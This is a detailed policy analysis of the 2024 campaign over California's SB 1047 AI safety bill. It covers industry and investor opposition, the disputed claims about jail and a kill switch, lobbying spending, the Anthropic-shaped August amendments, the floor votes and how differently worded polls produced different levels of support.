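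The alert overstated developers' duty by comparing the bill to a law that made engine designers guarantee that nobody could ever build a dangerous car around their engine, and held them automatically liable if somebody did. By then, the bill required developers to take reasonable care, and a developer who had done so would not have broken the law merely because a catastrophe followed. CalChamber also complained that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns, but the bill counted these only if they did damage on the scale of the other critical harms.

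The opponents lobbied the governor, the last veto point, before they had lost in the Assembly. CalChamber sent a copy of its March letter to his legislative office. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom for a veto on 22 August. Five days later, the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, the Bay Area Council and others made the same request in the letter behind the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. The Assembly voted the next day.

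### The large developers

Meta probably had the most at stake of the companies the bill would have covered. Google and OpenAI mainly sell access to models they run on their own computers, but Meta publishes the parameters of its Llama models and cannot supervise what people do with them. People had downloaded Llama models more than 300 million times by August 2024.

In June, Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, this was the first time Meta had publicly attacked state regulation of AI. Sherman was right that nobody had agreed on benchmarks for the tests the bill required. But Meta had already promised the White House that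 it would test its models, so it must have thought some useful testing was possible. The bill added a penalty for testing badly, which is a bigger worry when nobody has defined good testing.

Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. OpenAI did not publicly oppose the bill until August, when it wrote a letter that contained few arguments of its own, according to Lovely's *Lies and deception*.

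Local News Matters reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about the bill's whistleblower protections in their long letters to legislators. Opposing those protections would have been awkward that summer, just after the press had revealed how OpenAI treated departing staff.

### Why investors fought a bill that did not cover them

The loudest opponents were investors in start-ups, most of which would have had no duties under SB 1047. They included Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), one of the largest venture capital firms in Silicon Valley, and Y Combinator, which funds and trains very young companies. In June, more than 130 start-up founders signed a letter circulated by Y Combinator, warning that vague language in the bill could "kill California tech". The National Venture Capital Association joined the opposition on 6 August, representing an industry that had invested in more than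 4,200 Californian AI start-ups since 2020 (NVCA, 2024).

A venture capital firm can solve a collective action problem for the companies it invests in. Suppose a bill would cost each of 100 start-ups $200,000, and a $1 million campaign would stop it. No start-up would pay for that campaign alone. An investor that owned 15 per cent of each would lose $3 million if the bill passed, so it would pay. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) reported more than $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI developers, so even a small cost to each developer would have mattered to the firm.

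The firm also worried about what other states would do. Anjney Midha, one of its partners, said on a podcast in June that the bill would set a precedent with consequences inside and outside the United States. If several states were likely to copy California's bill, stopping it was worth much more than the cost of complying with it.

Wiener contacted Y Combinator in 2023, while drafting the bill. In July 2024, he complained that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal for improving it. He told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

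### Whether start-ups were really exempt

Andreessen Horowitz disputed that the bill spared start-ups, but two of its arguments were weak. In the first, it pointed out that many start-ups, including several it had invested in, had raised well over $100 million to train models. But the bill's $100 million threshold applied to the cost of the computing power for one model. A company that raises that much also has to pay for staff, data, failed experiments and its other models.

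The firm also listed three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations, which it called a threshold in the bill, and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. But that threshold applied only to retraining a model the bill already covered. A model trained from scratch had to exceed 10^26 operations to be covered, and none of the three did.

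The firm's better argument was that the retraining rule, in the version it read, had no minimum cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, as Wiener estimated, then 3 × 10^25 would cost about $30 million. A well-funded start-up could afford that, and computing power was getting cheaper. The firm also cited an estimate that the computing power used in training was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, developers whose best models used a tenth of the main threshold would cross it in about 20 months. The $100 million minimum would have kept many of them out, but the number of covered companies would probably have grown.

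### The dependence on open-weight models

Most start-ups had a simpler reason to worry. A company that builds, say, a legal assistant can download an open-weight model, retrain it on contracts and sell the result without paying for the original training run. It would have no duties under SB 1047, but if the large developers stopped publishing their models, it would have to pay one of them for access or find a model from abroad.

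That depended on how much risk a developer took on by publishing a model, and on this point the opponents had a good case. Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible for a retrained copy unless whoever retrained it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The Assembly privacy committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety over such a wide range. Its analysis, which CalMatters also reproduces, cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. OpenAI had said that retraining could begin to change a model's behaviour after roughly 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million. Someone could therefore make a safe model dangerous very cheaply, and the original developer might still be responsible for it.

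Meta argued that developers would therefore publish less. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but predicted that open models near the frontier would gradually be phased out. This claim was more careful than the common one that SB 1047 would ban open-source AI, and harder to refute because it was about what a few companies would choose to do later.

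The bill's supporters replied that developers were already running this risk. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Senator Wiener pointed out that anyone harmed by a model can sue its developer under ordinary tort law, whatever the model cost. Andreessen Horowitz answered that contracts between developers and users usually bar negligence claims for purely financial losses. Such contracts may protect a developer from a disappointed customer, but they would not help much against the families of people killed by a weapon, who have no contract with the developer and have lost more than money. Developers could therefore already expect lawsuits over many of the worst harms SB 1047 addressed.

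The founders' fear of new liability was exaggerated, but it had some basis, because the bill added duties that applied before any harm occurred. Wiener played this down when he told the two firms that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The bill's text at the time set civil penalties for violating the bill, which a developer could do without causing a catastrophe.

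Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill would burden interstate trade more than it would benefit Californians, which the Supreme Court has read the Constitution to forbid. It added that developers could escape the bill by leaving California, because nothing in the text tied its duties to doing business there. The second argument weakens the first, since a law that companies can avoid by moving burdens trade elsewhere less. Wiener maintained that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in the state, as California's privacy law does.

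### The claim that developers could go to jail

The most disputed sentence of the campaign was the warning in Y Combinator's letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*).

The claim came from a provision that was in the bill until August. It required a developer of a covered model to certify its compliance to the state under penalty of perjury. The certificate had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and the risk that the developer's precautions would fail to prevent them. Perjury in California carries a maximum sentence of four years.

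But the claim was false as worded, because perjury requires a person to state something they know to be false. Wiener was right that good-faith mistakes are not perjury, so a developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed it, though one who hid an alarming test result could have faced prosecution. Most of the founders who signed the letter ran companies too small to need a certificate.

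Defenders of the claim that the bill would jail people for lack of foresight offered narrower versions of it. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quoted "under penalty of perjury" from the bill and suggested that prosecutors might investigate a company after someone misused its model, which it compared to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang. Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged that perjury requires knowledge of the facts. It objected that executives would have to swear to vague predictions, and that lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates less informative. This is a reasonable criticism of the provision, but it has little to do with the original claim.

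The claim was still effective because a founder could understand it in a few seconds, while the rebuttal required explaining perjury law. It also made a bill about a handful of giant companies feel like a personal threat to people who ran small ones. That helped opponents mobilize a diffuse group, which is usually hard to do because each member has little at stake.

### The claim about a kill switch

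The kill-switch claim was more accurate, at least at first. The bill's early text left open whether a "full shutdown" had to include copies on other people's computers. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it, so if the duty covered those copies, the developer of a covered model could not lawfully have released its weights.

Wiener wrote in July that he had never intended this and did not believe the bill had ever required it. The bill's text was less clear. An early attempt to fix it excluded certain models whose users held a licence, but CalChamber found the wording very hard to interpret. The Assembly privacy committee called the requirement "a source of constant consternation for the open-source community" and rewrote it in June. The new version excluded derivatives outside the developer's control and let developers build the shutdown mechanism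 into the hardware that ran a model instead of the model itself.

In August, Andreessen Horowitz was still objecting to the bill's shutdown requirement. It argued that the requirement exempted only derivatives outside the developer's control, so it still applied to every original covered model, wherever it was. But the bill already treated even an unmodified copy of a model as a derivative, so on that reading the requirement didn't apply to a copy that a stranger had downloaded. The firm also warned that hackers could exploit a shutdown mechanism. That is a fair point about badly designed mechanisms, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch the servers off.

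The claim was reasonable in the spring but mostly wrong by July, and opponents kept using the phrase. In its August alert, CalChamber objected that developers would have to implement a kill switch, without mentioning that the requirement did not cover copies outside the developers' control.

### Researchers and open-source groups

Several well-known researchers also opposed the bill. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but thought their fears of catastrophe far-fetched. He argued that governments should regulate how people use AI and leave research and development alone. Andrew Ng, who has taught AI to a huge online audience and runs a fund that starts AI companies, objected that even leading researchers disagree about how to protect models from misuse, so a developer could not know which precautions a court would find appropriate.

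Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, opposed the bill in an August opinion article for Fortune. She argued that it would punish developers for what others did with their models, discourage them from publishing models, and so deprive universities of models to study. Li had co-founded World Labs, a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, which gave her a financial tie to one of the bill's main opponents. But her concern for universities predated the company, and she had spent years asking the federal government to provide academics with computing power, much as CalCompute would have done in California.

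Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, told CalMatters that if the bill passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the six best open models already came from China, according to a ranking system he had helped to create. The bill failed, but the best open-weight models are now Chinese. Passing SB 1047 might have sped up the change.

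All four researchers had commercial ties to the industry, unlike most of the eminent scholars who supported the bill. These ties don't make them wrong, and people who build on open models are likely to notice problems that others miss. But their arguments overlapped heavily with those of the companies and investors, so they gave the opposition more prestige than new evidence.

Some open-source groups took a milder position. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener on 8 August with EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its own models, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for others. They supported the bill's goals, thanked his office for listening, and asked for changes to protect open-source developers. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched, also presents itself as a voice for open AI, but it asked for a veto.

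### What the state lobbying reports show

California makes companies and groups that employ lobbyists report their lobbying spending each quarter. They don't have to break this down by bill (CalMatters, 2024), so outsiders can't say exactly how much was spent on the fight over SB 1047.

Meta and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state on SB 1047 and dozens of other matters from January to June 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times. LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* (2024) puts Google's average at about $261,000 a quarter over that period, which leaves a little under $280,000 for Meta over the half-year. The two companies accounted for about 0.3 per cent of the approximately $252 million that all organisations spent lobbying the state in those six months.

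Google then spent $10.7 million from July to September, its highest quarterly total ever in California. It was mainly fighting two other bills, which would have made large technology platforms pay for journalism. Google gave $7 million to CCIA, which had also opposed SB 1047 since March, and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association. The two groups spent $9.7 million on media consulting and ran advertisements against the journalism bills.

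Apart from those two payments, Google spent about $950,000, spread over more than 30 bills, the governor's office and several state agencies. An equal split among the bills would have given SB 1047 roughly $30,000. It probably got more because it was one of Google's priorities, but it can only have accounted for a small part of the record total. Wiener told LAist that Google's work against his bill in the Capitol was "not a tidal wave of activity" and that the company was much more active online.

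Amazon spent more than $918,000 in the same quarter. Meta spent nearly $366,000, more than double its quarterly average for the first half of the year. Both companies also had a stake in the journalism bills, so these totals don't show how much they spent on SB 1047.

Google's spending that summer suggests how much it thought it had to lose from each bill. The legislator who wrote one of the journalism bills expected it to raise $500 million a year from the large platforms, and Google responded with millions of dollars in advertising. It did nothing comparable against SB 1047. It may have expected the safety bill to cost it much less, or it may have seen that investors, other developers and perhaps the governor would stop the bill, and left the expense to them. Either way, the largest companies had plenty more money to spend, and a legislator negotiating with them would have known it.

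Google also gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on a single day, 13 September. The legislature had already voted on SB 1047, so the money could not have influenced that vote, though it might have earned goodwill for the following year. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall attempt, well before anyone had drafted the bill.

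Federal lobbying reports cover Congress and the federal government, not Sacramento, so their figures should not be added to the state totals. According to Axios (2024), Andreessen Horowitz spent $660,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2024 and $450,000 in the third. Over the same two quarters, OpenAI spent $460,000 and then $430,000, while Anthropic spent $150,000 and then $220,000. This spending shows that the firms could afford lobbyists.

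The bill's supporters also had money. Tallinn's grants to two of the three sponsors in 2024 came to about $1.67 million, roughly twice what Meta and Google reported spending in California in the first half of the year. This comparison overstates the sponsors' funding for SB 1047, because the grants also covered other work.

The Service Employees International Union, an ally of the bill's sponsors, has reported nearly $82 million in California lobbying expenses since 2005, according to CalMatters. Google spent $6.2 million from 2005 to 2023. The bill's supporters could have outspent Google's usual lobbying in the state if they had all made SB 1047 their main priority, but the union had other priorities.

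## How the bill was amended in 2024

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between 20 March and 22 August 2024, five times in each house, according to the bill's legislative history. The Senate's amendments kept the bill's basic design, and the important changes came in the Assembly. In June, the privacy committee mostly made the bill stricter. In August, when the appropriations committee could still have killed the bill and the governor had yet to consider it, Wiener gave developers much of what they wanted. He relied heavily on a list of requested changes from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude.

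The table compares the February text, the text as the privacy committee amended it in June, and the final (enrolled) version that went to the governor.

| Provision | February | June | Enrolled | Who pressed for the change | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | Same as June | Wiener's own amendment | Start-ups |
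| Exemption for models certified harmless | Yes | None | None | Privacy committee | Supporters |
| Retraining that makes a new covered model | No fixed amount | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP and over $10 million | Andreessen Horowitz, Anthropic | Small companies that retrain models |
| Shutdown duty | Unclear for copies held by others | Excludes derivatives held by others | Only models the developer controls | Open-source developers, CalChamber | Developers of open-weight models |
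| Outside audits | Not required | Required before release from 2028 | Required every year from 2026 | Future of Life Institute, privacy committee | Supporters |
| Legal standard | "Reasonably exclude" danger | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" | Developers | Developers |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division | The division, under a five-member board | A nine-member board and an existing agency | Anthropic | Developers |
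| False certificates | Perjury | Perjury | No mention of perjury | Founders, CalChamber, Anthropic | Executives |
| Fines | For any violation | For any violation | Only after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic | Developers |
| Safety protocol | Copy to the state | Copy to the state | Published, with redactions | Anthropic | The public |
| Whistleblowers | Employees | Employees | Also contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Former OpenAI staff, privacy committee | Workers |
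| Uniform pricing | Yes | Yes | None | Anthropic | Cloud companies, large developers |

### The cost floor and retrained models

Wiener's own amendments of 5 June added the $100 million minimum. The bill now applied to a model trained from scratch only if training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. The threshold, measured in operations, would therefore have risen as computing got cheaper. At $1 per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If the price then halved, the same run would cost $50 million, and a developer could use twice as many operations before the bill applied.

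The dollar threshold protected start-ups but somewhat weakened the bill's safety protections. The privacy committee let the state adjust the threshold for computing operations from 2027, but not the dollar threshold. If models costing $60 million turned out to be dangerous, only the legislature could bring them under the bill. The European Union's AI Act used a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's.

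The June amendments also settled how much retraining made someone else responsible for a model. On 5 June, the bill required more than 25 per cent of the computing power used to train the original. The committee changed this to a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, which is 30 per cent of the original training for a model just over the main threshold but 3 per cent for a model ten times larger. The biggest developers could therefore hand over responsibility after proportionally less retraining.

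In August, legislators added the $10 million minimum. Anthropic had asked for $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. At the prices Wiener estimated, 3 × 10^25 operations already cost about $30 million, so the new minimum would have made no difference until prices fell by two thirds. Its immediate value was probably to reassure founders, who could compare $10 million with their company's budget much more easily than 3 × 10^25 operations.

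The enrolled bill appears to contain a drafting mistake. It counted a retrained copy as a "derivative", for which the original developer remained responsible, only if the retraining cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the bill treated a copy retrained for $50,000 as neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one, though cheap retraining was what had worried the privacy committee. The bill directed courts to interpret it liberally, but a developer's lawyers would have noticed the gap.

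### What the privacy committee changed

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains the committee's other amendments. The largest removed the "limited duty exemption", the later name for the rule that excused developers who could certify in advance that a model was harmless. CalChamber had called the need to judge an untrained model a "perpetual catch-22". The committee agreed that the exemption was confusing. It also thought that a bill based on the idea that very large models are risky should not excuse some of them. Removing the exemption made the bill stricter than the version CalChamber had criticized, because every developer of a covered model now had the full set of duties.

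The committee also closed several loopholes. Under the old text, a developer could copy a model to other machines and argue that the copy was a derivative, exempt from most of the bill. The definition of "developer" excluded computing clusters, and the committee wondered what would happen if OpenAI bought one to train its next model. The committee also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, replacing a requirement to "refrain" from doing so, which arguably meant only that they should try not to.

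Another amendment changed what counted as a critical harm. The June version covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The committee pointed out that this might exclude a robot's stabbing of many people, since its maker could have stabbed them with a knife instead. It replaced this test with a narrower exception for information that was already public. Wiener agreed to keep working on the wording, and the enrolled bill limited the exception to information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

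Before the hearing, the bill made outside audits optional for developers. The committee made them compulsory from 2028, and a developer would have needed an auditor's certificate before using or releasing a model. The final bill moved the first audit up to 2026 but dropped the certificate. Developers had to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, but they could release a model even if the report found that they were breaking the rules.

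The amendments also expanded whistleblower protection. Wiener promised the privacy committee that he would work on this with the judiciary committee, which heard the bill on 2 July. The enrolled bill let workers report to the Labor Commissioner as well as the attorney general. They could report a dangerous model even if it was too small for the bill to cover and their employer had broken no law. Developers had to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send anyone who used it monthly updates on the investigation.

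These changes were victories for a diffuse interest. The supporters won them on technical details, where they were strongest because a good explanation could change the text without campaign money. The committee's staff clearly took the danger seriously, calling the bill's duties "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect of the industry.

### Anthropic's terms

By late July the bill was heading for the Assembly Appropriations Committee, whose chair, Buffy Wicks, could hold it there without a recorded vote. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to her. The company did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to if legislators made all the changes it listed. It said it "may or may not" support the bill if they made only some.

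Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", the idea that developers should have a safety plan, tell the public the truth about it, and have a reason to make it work. It objected to the state judging the contents of the plan and fining companies before anything had gone wrong. It argued that nobody yet knew the best practices, so a state agency might well enforce the wrong ones. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's own policy, the first of its kind in the industry, and still found many ambiguities when they applied it to a product launch.

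It proposed deterrence instead. Each company would decide what to put in its protocol and publish it. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only if the company failed to publish or follow the protocol, lied about it, or posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would consider how good the protocol was. If it fell short of best practice and that had materially contributed to the catastrophe, the company would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

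The trade associations thought that only the person who misused a model should be responsible for the harm. Anthropic disagreed. It accepted that courts would not blame a laptop's maker for a terrorist attack planned on the laptop, because the maker could not have prevented it. But it argued that developers can train a model to refuse to help with an attack, so they have a duty to try.

Anthropic also thought deterrence would appeal to people who doubted the danger, since sceptical companies could ignore the risk "at their own peril". This is the weakest part of the argument, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

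### The August package

The committee placed the bill on its suspense file on 7 August and passed it, with amendments, by 11 votes to 3 on 15 August. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models and the existing Government Operations Agency took over some of its work, including the power to revise the computing threshold and set binding rules for auditors. The governor would have appointed five of the board's nine members, so a governor who feared an overzealous regulator could have chosen most of the people who approved its rules.

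Company officers still had to sign an annual statement of compliance, but the bill no longer mentioned perjury, which had been the basis for the claim that developers could go to jail. The enrolled bill also limited the shutdown duty to models that the developer controlled, which resolved the complaint that Andreessen Horowitz was still making on 2 August.

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" had wider effects. The June version of the bill required a developer's protocol to provide reasonable assurance that the company would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk, which critics took to mean something close to a guarantee. Reasonable care requires only the precautions a sensible company would have taken, even if they failed. The change brought the bill's central duty closer to the ordinary care that, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee had noted, the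 state's Civil Code already required.

The bill still added to that law by directing courts to consider the quality of the company's protocol, whether the company had followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. Anthropic had asked for the protocol's quality to count. A family suing after a disaster could have held the company to its published protocol.

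The amendments also changed when the attorney general could act. Under the June version, the attorney general could seek a fine for any violation, but could ask a court to stop a company or order its model deleted only if there was harm or an imminent threat. The enrolled bill allowed fines only if there was harm or an imminent threat, but let the attorney general seek a court order over any violation, even before harm occurred. It dropped the explicit power to order deletion, although a court could still grant "any other relief" it thought appropriate.

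Some of the amendments went against the bill's own supporters. Anthropic had asked legislators to delete the rules on uniform pricing, which it considered irrelevant to preventing catastrophes, and they did. Those rules mattered most to Economic Security California Action, the sponsor that worried about the power of the cloud companies. The enrolled bill kept CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, but only set up a consortium to plan it, subject to funding in a later budget.

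Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*).

### What Anthropic gave in return

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill", which was a fair description. Legislators fully granted three of Anthropic's six main requests: abolishing the division, deleting the pricing rules and making the protocol's quality count in court. They partly granted its request on enforcement before harm, but refused to drop the identity checks on cloud customers or narrow the protection for whistleblowers. They also kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days.

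In return, Anthropic gave the bill a partial endorsement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but "we are not certain of this". Amodei never asked Newsom to sign it. He also listed the company's remaining concerns, mainly the attorney general's power to seek court orders and the possibility that audits would come to focus on things other than safety.

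The letter still helped the bill. Anthropic, which would have had to obey the law, told the governor that the burden was probably feasible for companies like itself. This undercut opponents who said that nobody could comply. The letter also gave him a reason to act soon, because Anthropic thought models might be open to serious misuse in as little as one to three years. But he could also quote the letter to justify a veto.

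Anthropic was reportedly under pressure from employees who wanted it to back the bill and from Amazon, which had invested $4 billion in the company. Anthropic mentioned neither source of pressure in its two letters, so it is hard to tell how much either mattered. Two of its July requests, on the pricing rules and the customer checks, would have helped Amazon directly because both measures applied to companies that rent out computing power. Anthropic had its own reasons for both requests, and said the checks duplicated federal requirements. The pressure from employees may help explain why Anthropic still leaned towards the bill after getting only half of what it asked for.

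By August 2024, legislators had removed many of SB 1047's technical mandates at Anthropic's request. In 2025, when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Wiener's next AI safety bill, it still contrasted that bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

### OpenAI's letter

OpenAI came out against the bill the same day Anthropic wrote to Newsom. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in a letter to Wiener that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models, because they affect national security and a patchwork of state laws would be hard to follow. Kwon also warned that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

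Wiener agreed that Congress would be the best place for such a law, but said it had not passed one and he doubted it would. He repeated that the bill would still cover a developer that moved its headquarters out of California but kept doing business there. He also noted that the letter did not criticise any provision of the bill.

Anthropic had made the same point about national security but drawn the opposite conclusion. It accepted that federal rules might be better in theory but feared that Congress would not act in time. The companies differed mainly over what California should do in the meantime.

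Anthropic had given Wiener a list of changes it wanted, and OpenAI had not. Wiener could change a definition or extend a deadline, but he could not satisfy OpenAI's preference for federal regulation by amending a state bill. OpenAI also had little reason to propose amendments. If it expected Newsom to veto the bill, the law would stay as it was without OpenAI conceding anything.

### Which opponents moved

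None of the main opponents withdrew. CalChamber and the other trade associations kept calling for the bill's defeat after the committee softened it. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited Wiener with adding flexibility and clarity, but told Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas that the bill's basic construction still had "substantial problems".

In July, Anthropic attributed much of the opposition to provisions outside the bill's safety core and thought that removing them could broaden support. Legislators removed several of the most unpopular ones, but opponents raised other objections or repeated their old ones. Anthropic could reply that legislators adopted only half of the changes it proposed, and did so too late. It told Newsom that the bill's backers had underrated the importance of avoiding unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". Both points have some merit, but the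 trade associations had opposed the bill since March and wanted either a federal law or no law at all.

The way legislatures bargain was probably a bigger obstacle. If amendments cut a bill's cost to a firm from $20 million to $8 million, the firm would still save $8 million by defeating the bill, and nothing obliges it to stop trying. Parties to a business deal make their concessions at the same time, but a legislator who amends a bill concedes before opponents give anything in return. Anthropic's conditional offer partly solved this problem, because the company had put its terms in writing and would have looked unreliable if it had ignored the changes. Wiener had no such promise from the bill's other critics. Investors who feared that other states would copy California had even less reason to be satisfied, because a milder law might spread more easily.

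The committee approved the amendments and released the bill from the suspense file in the same vote. The concessions may well have been necessary for that release, although nobody outside the negotiations can be sure that the committee would have held the bill without them.

### Whether the amendments gutted the bill

Some critics said the August amendments had gutted SB 1047. The sponsors replied that its core had survived, and the enrolled text mostly supports them. It still required developers to secure covered models, follow a safety protocol, assess the danger before release and report incidents, and it still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The public would have seen more than under the June text, because developers now had to publish their protocols as well as send them to the state.

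The critics had a stronger case on enforcement. Under the earlier text, a company that skipped its tests risked a fine even if nothing went wrong. Under the enrolled bill, the worst it could expect was a court order to do the tests, unless there was harm or an imminent threat. A company that cared only about money would then worry mainly about being sued after a catastrophe. Suppose a test costs $3 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in 10,000, preventing $10 million of expected harm. A company worth $20 billion can't lose more than that, so the test would save its owners only $2 million, and they would skip it.

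Court orders, audits and whistleblowers could have made up some of the difference by exposing careless companies before a disaster. But the amendments removed the specialist division that would have reviewed developers' certificates every year, so the attorney general's office would have had to find that expertise elsewhere. The word "weakened" in Zeff's headline describes the result more accurately than "gutted".

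The August amendments fit the theory of concentrated interests well, since they cut costs for identifiable firms just as a veto was becoming a real threat. The June amendments fit it badly, as does the survival of audits, customer checks and broad whistleblower protection, all of which large companies disliked. Supporters made concessions in August, but they kept more of the bill than the theory predicts for a purely diffuse interest.

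### The floor votes

The official history, which cites the pages of each house's journal, records the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly on 28 August and 30 to 9 in the Senate the next day. Some accounts give 49 to 15 and 29 to 9. Late changes probably explain the difference in the Assembly. The *Assembly Daily Journal* (California State Assembly, 2024) shows members changing their votes after several other roll calls that day, and one switch from aye to no would turn 49 to 15 into 48 to 16. A late aye would explain the difference in the Senate.

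Wicks, Rivas and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, voted for the bill. So did two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron. Fifteen members did not vote. The bill passed with 48 votes, seven more than it needed.

Opposition grew as the bill moved through the Assembly, from zero votes against it in the privacy committee to three in appropriations. It also grew in the Senate between May and August, although the August bill was easier on developers in most respects. The concessions may have prevented even more opposition, but they did not win over the bill's opponents in either house. The legislature sent SB 1047 to Newsom on 9 September.

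## What the opinion polls showed

By the time SB 1047 reached Newsom, each side could cite a poll in which Californians agreed with it. Support in the state ranged from 28 to 77 per cent across polls, mostly because pollsters described the bill so differently.

Nearly everyone who paid for a poll had a stake in the result. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The national organisation behind another sponsor hired YouGov to poll voters across the country, using the questions listed in Economic Security Project (2024). The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, ran three polls alone, starting with AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), and a fourth with Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill. On the other side, the California Chamber of Commerce commissioned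 a poll from Bold Decision, summarised in Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). Only USC's *State poll* (2024), by academics at three Californian universities, had no campaign behind it.

| Who paid for or ran the poll | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | 77% for |
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | 59% for, 20% against |
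| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | 65% for, 25% against |
| California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% for, 46% against |
| AIPI | August | California voters | 70% for |
| Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 US voters | 78% for |
| AIPI and Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% for, 25% against |
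| USC, Cal State Long Beach, Cal Poly Pomona | 12–25 September | 1,685 likely California voters | 57% for, 15% against |

The two polls from early August were similar enough to come close to an experiment. AIPI and the Chamber each polled about 1,000 Californians online, less than a week apart, but their figures for support differed by 37 points. Their margins of error were about five and three points, so chance cannot explain the gap.

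### What people read before they answered

Few people could be expected to know the bill already, so each campaign's pollster described it first. The key phrases were as follows.

| Poll | What the bill would do | The danger without it | The danger with it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and YouGov | Make companies test their models and "add reasonable safeguards" | Biological weapons, a power grid shutdown, financial disruption | None given | 77%, 78% |
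| AIPI, July | Require safety tests, with liability for companies that neglect "appropriate precautions" | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Red tape, companies leaving, harm to small and open-source developers | 59% |
| AIPI and Ball | Require safety protocols, audits and certification, and create "a new state board" | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | "Centralization of power", harm to open-source AI | 62% |
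| Chamber | Create an agency to determine "how AI models can be developed" and fine "small startup companies" | None given | Companies leaving with "investment and jobs" | 28% |

David Binder Research and YouGov polled different populations four months apart, using almost the same text, and got almost the same result. Respondents read about reasonable safeguards against biological weapons but no drawbacks, so it is surprising that nearly a quarter did not support the bill. When Binder described the bill's main provisions in more detail, support rose to 82 per cent.

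AIPI's July question included the opponents' case, and support was 18 points lower than in Binder's poll. But the wording favored the bill, because AIPI had the opponents accuse its supporters of "fear mongering", which is a weaker argument than several the opponents actually made.

The Chamber's question did not mention safety, testing or catastrophe, so respondents could not tell from it what the new agency was for. Just before it, they had read that AI could bring California, a state of about 40 million people, $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. The question also included a warning that small start-ups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines". Under the bill, a developer could have faced a first fine of $20 million only if its model had cost at least $200 million to develop, excluding labour.

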